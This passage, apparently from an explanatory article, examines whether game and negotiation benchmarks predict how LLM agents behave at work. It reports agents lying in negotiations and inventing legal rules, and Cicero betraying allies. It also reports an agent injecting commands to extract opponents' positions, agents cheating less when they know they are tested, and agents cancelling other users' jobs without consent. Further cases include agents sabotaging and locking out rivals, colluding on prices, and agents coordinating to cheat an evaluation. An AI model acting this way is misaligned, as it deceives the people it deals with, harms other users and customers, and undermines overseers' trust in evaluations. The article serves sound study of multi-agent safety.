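| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 40 | 95% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 27 | 83% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 11 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 16 | 15% | 100% |

Grok 3 earned as large a share as GPT-5.2 but usually miscalculated what its own deals were worth, so an owner who relied on its reports would often be misinformed. Claude's formatting failures were less serious, since it often added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer, but they could still break an automated system.

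Many of the lies are familiar bargaining tactics. In one price negotiation, a homeowner with a budget of $17,000 called an offer of about $9,500 "truly my max". People who haggle expect this kind of bluff, but they may be less forgiving of a recruiter, played by Gemini 3 Pro, who invented a legal rule against a job rotation that the company could offer.

The lies seem to have gained the models little. In negotiations with several issues, Zhu and colleagues estimate that an agent would take 3.2 percentage points more of the pie if it told one more lie per message than its opponent. A more realistic gap of three lies in ten messages corresponds to a gain of about 1 point. The estimate is a correlation, so lying may not have caused even that gain.

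A second judge scored each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable they seemed for repeat business, based on qualities such as integrity and reliability. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 scored highest. Within a negotiation, a party who scored 10 points higher than the other on the 100-point scale tended to get a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. The judge may have rewarded generosity or penalized hard bargaining. Each exercise was a single negotiation, so negotiators could not benefit later from a good reputation.

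Measures of the final deal can also miss losses from delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to the delay, depending on how patient the parties were.

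Two groups can achieve similar gains while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models created similar total surplus in a trading game. The models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions guided by ideas of fairness.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The best-known AI negotiator before the current models was Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players control European powers and compete for territories called supply centres. They talk privately before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time. No player can get far without allies, but only one can win outright, so most alliances eventually break.

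Cicero used a planner to choose moves and a language model to write messages that fit them. In an online league against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because its messages were supposed to reflect the moves it intended to make. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a later survey of AI deception, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there. Cicero's design also allowed less deliberate betrayals, in which it could promise a move it really planned, change the plan after talking to someone else, and never tell the first player.

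### Did Cicero win by talking?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined both Cicero's honesty and the source of its success. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The people knew that bots were taking part. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have been expected to win about 14 if all players were equally skilled. Better evidence of its strength is that it finished with more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers. The difference was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

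To test whether talking helped, the researchers ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent unrestricted messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a confidence interval that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

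Cicero's tactics were therefore strong enough to win without much help from its messages, at least against itself. The test is weaker evidence about games with people, who might distrust a silent player and gang up on it. Cicero was also hard to persuade, so messages between copies had little chance of helping. A direct test would have people play against both talking and silent versions of Cicero, but this study did not run one.

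The researchers measured persuasion in the games with people by recording the moves each player planned before the discussion. They counted persuasion as successful when the player switched to a move that someone else had suggested.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Human players were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when negotiating with other humans. Some of that gap may be due to distrust of bots rather than weaker arguments, since players became good at recognising Cicero as the game went on.

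Cicero was more honest than players thought. People judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet a program that compared promises with moves found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The program was unreliable, because only about half of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed betrayals that developed over a long conversation. Still, the results suggest that players' suspicions are a poor measure of honesty. People correctly identified only five lies among the 2,276 messages they sent each other.

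People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. As with the machine penalty, it is unclear whether people would lie less to an AI if the lies could hurt another person.

### When the AI's earnings might go to a person

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, and if the second refused it, the second made a counteroffer. If the first refused that, the first made a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of any later deal to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second.

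If both players care only about points, the game can be solved by working backwards. In the last stage, the first player can keep almost all 100 points, which by then are worth 36 to that player. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player has to offer 60 points in the middle stage, which are also worth 36 to the first player after one delay. That leaves 40 points for the second player, worth 16 to them after the same delay. The first player should therefore open by offering 16, and the second should accept.

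Very low offers were rare. One group of participants played with each other, and a second played with GPT-5.4, whose earnings went to nobody. In the third group, each participant's pay depended half the time on their own result and half the time on what an AI in the same role had earned from someone else, so refusing an AI's offer could cost another participant money.

| | Person | AI | AI whose earnings might pay a person |
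|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer to this partner | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 from this partner that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI slightly less than they offered each other. The possibility that a human would benefit didn't make them more generous, but it did make them more willing to accept an unequal offer, with refusals falling from 18 of 129 to 3 of 126. The AI nearly always offered 40 points, so a difference in its offers can't explain the change.

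Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing an unfair offer from a machine feels different when the refusal might also punish a person. The payment rule allows another explanation. The instructions told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but did not explicitly say that the AI's points could go to someone else. Anyone who thought this meant the AI they were playing with would have had a selfish reason to accept its offer. Most participants said they understood the rule, but many also said it hadn't strongly affected their decisions.

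If the effect is real, a company's bargaining agent might get more unequal offers accepted by mentioning the person it works for. But the beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant, and customers may feel less sympathy for a large firm.

### Do the same traits pay off with people?

MIT researchers ran a much larger competition among AI agents and found that the agents' style affected their results. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair's price, a rental agreement and a job. GPT-4.5 then rated each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as assertiveness and self-interest.

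Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones. In the two scenarios with several issues, they also created more value and earned more for themselves. Among completed deals alone, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. This comparison may understate how well warm agents negotiate, because they may close difficult negotiations that others would abandon. Those deals would earn them little and lower their average, even if they conceded nothing extra in other negotiations.

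The agent that claimed the most value made opponents reveal their positions by inserting commands into its messages, a trick that works only on machines. It then pressed them with the question "How am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. The agent with the best overall results prepared in writing before each negotiation and guarded its notes against such attacks. It ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and its opponents' satisfaction.

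Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the benefits of warmth extend to people, because ratings by people and by AI agents in the human part of the competition correlated at 0.54. But each data point is a person rather than an agent, so the correlation doesn't directly show that people and models like the same negotiators. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and a seller could satisfy a customer but get a lower price.

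We do not yet know whether warm or dominant agents earn more when negotiating with people. The human part of the study had collected 1,550 negotiations with 259 people, an average of about six for each of the 253 agents. The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 per agent, or about 25,000 in all. Testing a single trait would take far fewer negotiations. The experimenters could give one model warm instructions for some people and cold instructions for others, keep everything else the same, and count failed negotiations as zero.

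## What game scores say about agents at work

Most of the games described so far last a few minutes, and the result has no consequences for the model outside the game. People who put an agent to work need to know how it will behave over hours or days, with tools that change real files and bookings, alongside agents that work for someone else. A game score helps them only if it predicts that behaviour.

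The most direct check would be to compare how the same models rank in a game and at work. An easier check keeps the game's structure but replaces the payoff table with a realistic situation.

### From payoff tables to realistic stories

Pepijn Cobben and colleagues used an easier method in *GT-HarmBench*. They had GPT-5.1 search 1,612 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks and pick out the 604 that involve strategic choices by several parties. GPT-5.1 then matched these risks with six two-player games, wrote a story for each match, and graded the stories for realism and fit. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained. In one Prisoner's Dilemma story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Fifteen models each chose an action for both sides.

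On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of the scenarios. The rate was only 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but 77% in the games of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and crash if neither does.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also played CoopEval's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where all three defected almost every time, so their scores didn't distinguish them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, they reached the best joint outcome 75%, 59% and 18% of the time, respectively. The likely reason is that CoopEval told them to maximise their own points, whereas owners often leave an agent's goal less clear.

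Affonso's games predict results in the stories a little better. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model in those games, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. In the stories, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome in 98% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 9%. But GPT-5 Nano reached it in 49%, even though it cooperated only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's games.

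No fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other, because the size of the shift varies widely between models. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs and saw a shift towards self-interest, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 models and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

The mechanisms that support cooperation also ranked differently. Contracts worked best in CoopEval, but in the stories they raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 points, while a mediator raised it by 31. The two studies define these mechanisms differently, which may explain much of the reversal. With contracts in Chicken, models that read that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 38%.

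A test based on a story is still very different from a job. The model reads a few paragraphs and picks one of two actions. It cannot ask a question, look for a third option or find out later that it was wrong.

### Games the models already know

Contamination, where models repeat textbook answers to famous games, also affects experiments on groups. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) tests whether a model recognises a published coordination game and predicts that the players will all settle on one equilibrium. If it does, a convention that seems to arise spontaneously among agents may come from their training data.

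Removing the game's name, as Tewolde and colleagues did, only partly stops a model from recognising the game, because the pattern of payoffs is familiar too. A stronger test keeps the familiar setting but changes the payoffs so that a different choice earns more. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a lone defector gets 1.5 points instead of 3 and a lone cooperator gets 1.2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 points rather than 1.5 if the partner cooperates, and 1.2 rather than 1 if the partner defects. A model that is trying to maximise its points and still defects has probably recognised the game without checking the payoffs.

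The other way to keep models from reciting memorized answers is to use unfamiliar games. Cobben and colleagues included 28 new stories in which the same outcome is best for both sides, and nearly every model chose correctly every time. This rules out the simplest kind of recitation, but only for this game, which is the easiest. New tests also lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them.

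Superficial habits can also produce good scores. In coordination games with stated payoffs, two copies of a model picked the same option 85% of the time, but this fell by 10.5 percentage points when the experimenters shuffled the order of the options. Some of the apparent coordination came from picking whatever the prompt listed first. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites similar effects from the game's description and the model's player role. Testers therefore need to vary the option order and the roles as well as the payoffs.

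### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Cobben and colleagues had a language model search ten models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The average score was 0.34%, and no model exceeded 2%. These scores are reassuring only about awareness that the models wrote down. When Anthropic audited its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal state, it linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how this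 awareness changed the model's behaviour.

The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to run the same task with and without a sentence that reveals the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment of this kind, which its author calls tentative. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, chosen because models cheat on it. If the effect is general, games with payoff tables could make the newest models look better behaved than they are at work, because a payoff table is an obvious sign of an experiment.

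### Few runs and old models

Cobben and colleagues also repeated part of their benchmark five times with 13 of the models. The overall scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, because each is an average over 278 scenarios. But GPT-5.2's score on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone varied by 8 points. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were left out of the repeat because their companies had already withdrawn them.

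Cost keeps many researchers from testing the newest models. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) plan to release the 74 scenarios from *Worse Together*, and running a team of Claude Opus 5 agents through them once uses about 3.4 billion tokens. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still used older models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Cheap models are sometimes the right ones to test, since a business that runs many agents may choose them too, but their scores are weak evidence of what stronger models will do.

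Researchers can reduce these problems by publishing their code so that others can test each new model, and by reporting how much the results vary between runs. A finding that holds for several generations of models is more trustworthy than any single ranking.

### A shared lake

Even an accurate score for one agent may not predict how a group of them behaves, and developers publish little about group behavior. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found almost no group tests in the safety reports for new models, apart from a simulated business contest and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

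GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early test of agents in groups. The agents fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, then talk. *Theory of Scene* (2026) states that the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, that the fish left after each catch double, up to that limit, and that the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5.

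Suppose five agents start with a full lake of 100 units. If each takes 10 units a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group catches 600 units in a year. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the third catch empties the lake, for a total of 160 units.

GovSim's scores include how many months the fish last, how often they last the full year, the total catch, how unequal the catches are and how often agents take too much. No single score is enough. For example, agents that never fished would have a perfect survival record but catch nothing.

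In 2024, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of each catch, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models survived more often. Both findings suggest the early failures were due more to limited ability than to greed.

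Newer models do better. In one game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which adapts GovSim, five of eight models lasted all 12 rounds in every run. The published success rates differ by multiples of 20 percentage points, which suggests only five runs per model. A model that succeeded 55% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all five. The results also depend on the rules, as Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted an average of 10.4 rounds in that game and 4.6 in another.

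Agents can struggle with a similar problem in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

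### One agent for each user

Paliskara and colleagues studied shared resources in four settings that look like ordinary work. They compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinator that served everyone. They usually ran each of the 77 scenarios 20 times. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The team's agents could message each other.

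| What the users share | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI research jobs | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Machines that check code before a release | Value of code changes released, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

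In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Few of these failures resemble the betrayal that a Prisoner's Dilemma tests for. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the research teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. When Opus 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had usually offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had often not reached its working context by the time it paid.

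The experiment also exposed a conflict between good results and good conduct. In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it. A tester who counted only the value of finished work would reward agents for cancelling a colleague's job, and the colleague might reasonably object. (A language model decided whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human ones.)

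Each setting needed its own remedy:

- In the release setting, a lead agent and a shared list of priorities raised the team's score to 97%.
- In the clinic, instructions to insist on same-day bookings, finish them before ending the call and act on information from relatives raised success to 95%.
- For the personal assistants, the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed orders this way, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

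The clinic team did better than the coordinator after this change, but the researchers tested the instructions on the team, and a coordinator might have benefited from them too. A coordinator also has the advantage of seeing every request in one place, but users who compete with each other or want to keep their plans private may not accept one.

### When nobody checks the whole

Teams can fail even when every member has the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders.

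The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged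 from 12 to 17. Neither a model's ability nor its result on one task would have predicted how its team did on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Coders working on one part of the program rarely tested the whole. When they did notice that it missed sick patients, they often treated the failure as someone else's problem.

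Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for three behaviours: whether anyone in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. These behaviours therefore accounted for about 84% of the difference. This is a statistical association, and the same behaviours explained much less in the news task.

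Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. On average, putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager brought the gain to 32 points. That combination was also the most reliable in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may respond differently.

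A group's discussion can also fail to bring out what its members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while those only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. The agents had no reason to deceive each other, so a test of honesty or generosity would not have revealed the problem.

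### When cooperation is unwanted

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as in the sepsis teams. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that other people don't want.

Anthropic produced conflict by giving three agents the same program and telling each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out, so greater skill can help an agent win such a conflict as well as end it.

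Collusion is harder to detect from a game score because it looks like success. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Price competition is a social dilemma for sellers. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit and customers buy 30 units in total from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, each sells 10 units and earns 50. One who cuts the price to 14 sells all 30 and earns 120, but a price war would leave all three with nothing. Keeping the price at 15 is therefore the cooperative move, and a cartel that did so would get a perfect cooperation rate while its customers paid 150 more than they would at cost. The total payoff would not reveal this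 harm either, because the sellers gain exactly what the customers lose, so a tester has to report the customers' payoff separately.

Agents that cooperate with each other may also harm the people who run them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and tried to cheat the test they were taking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". In a public goods game, agents earn high scores for the same willingness to give up their own payoff for the group.

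Training agents to work together may make this more likely. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to take orders from a coordinating agent. Agents trained to resist outside influence may instead hold firmly to their own task and fight over it, as the three programmers did.

A test of cooperation therefore needs cases in which the agent should refuse to cooperate. One design would use the same payoffs twice, once for sellers who can cooperate to keep prices high and once for farmers who can cooperate to save water in a drought. An agent that cooperates equally in both cases is ignoring the harm to the sellers' customers.
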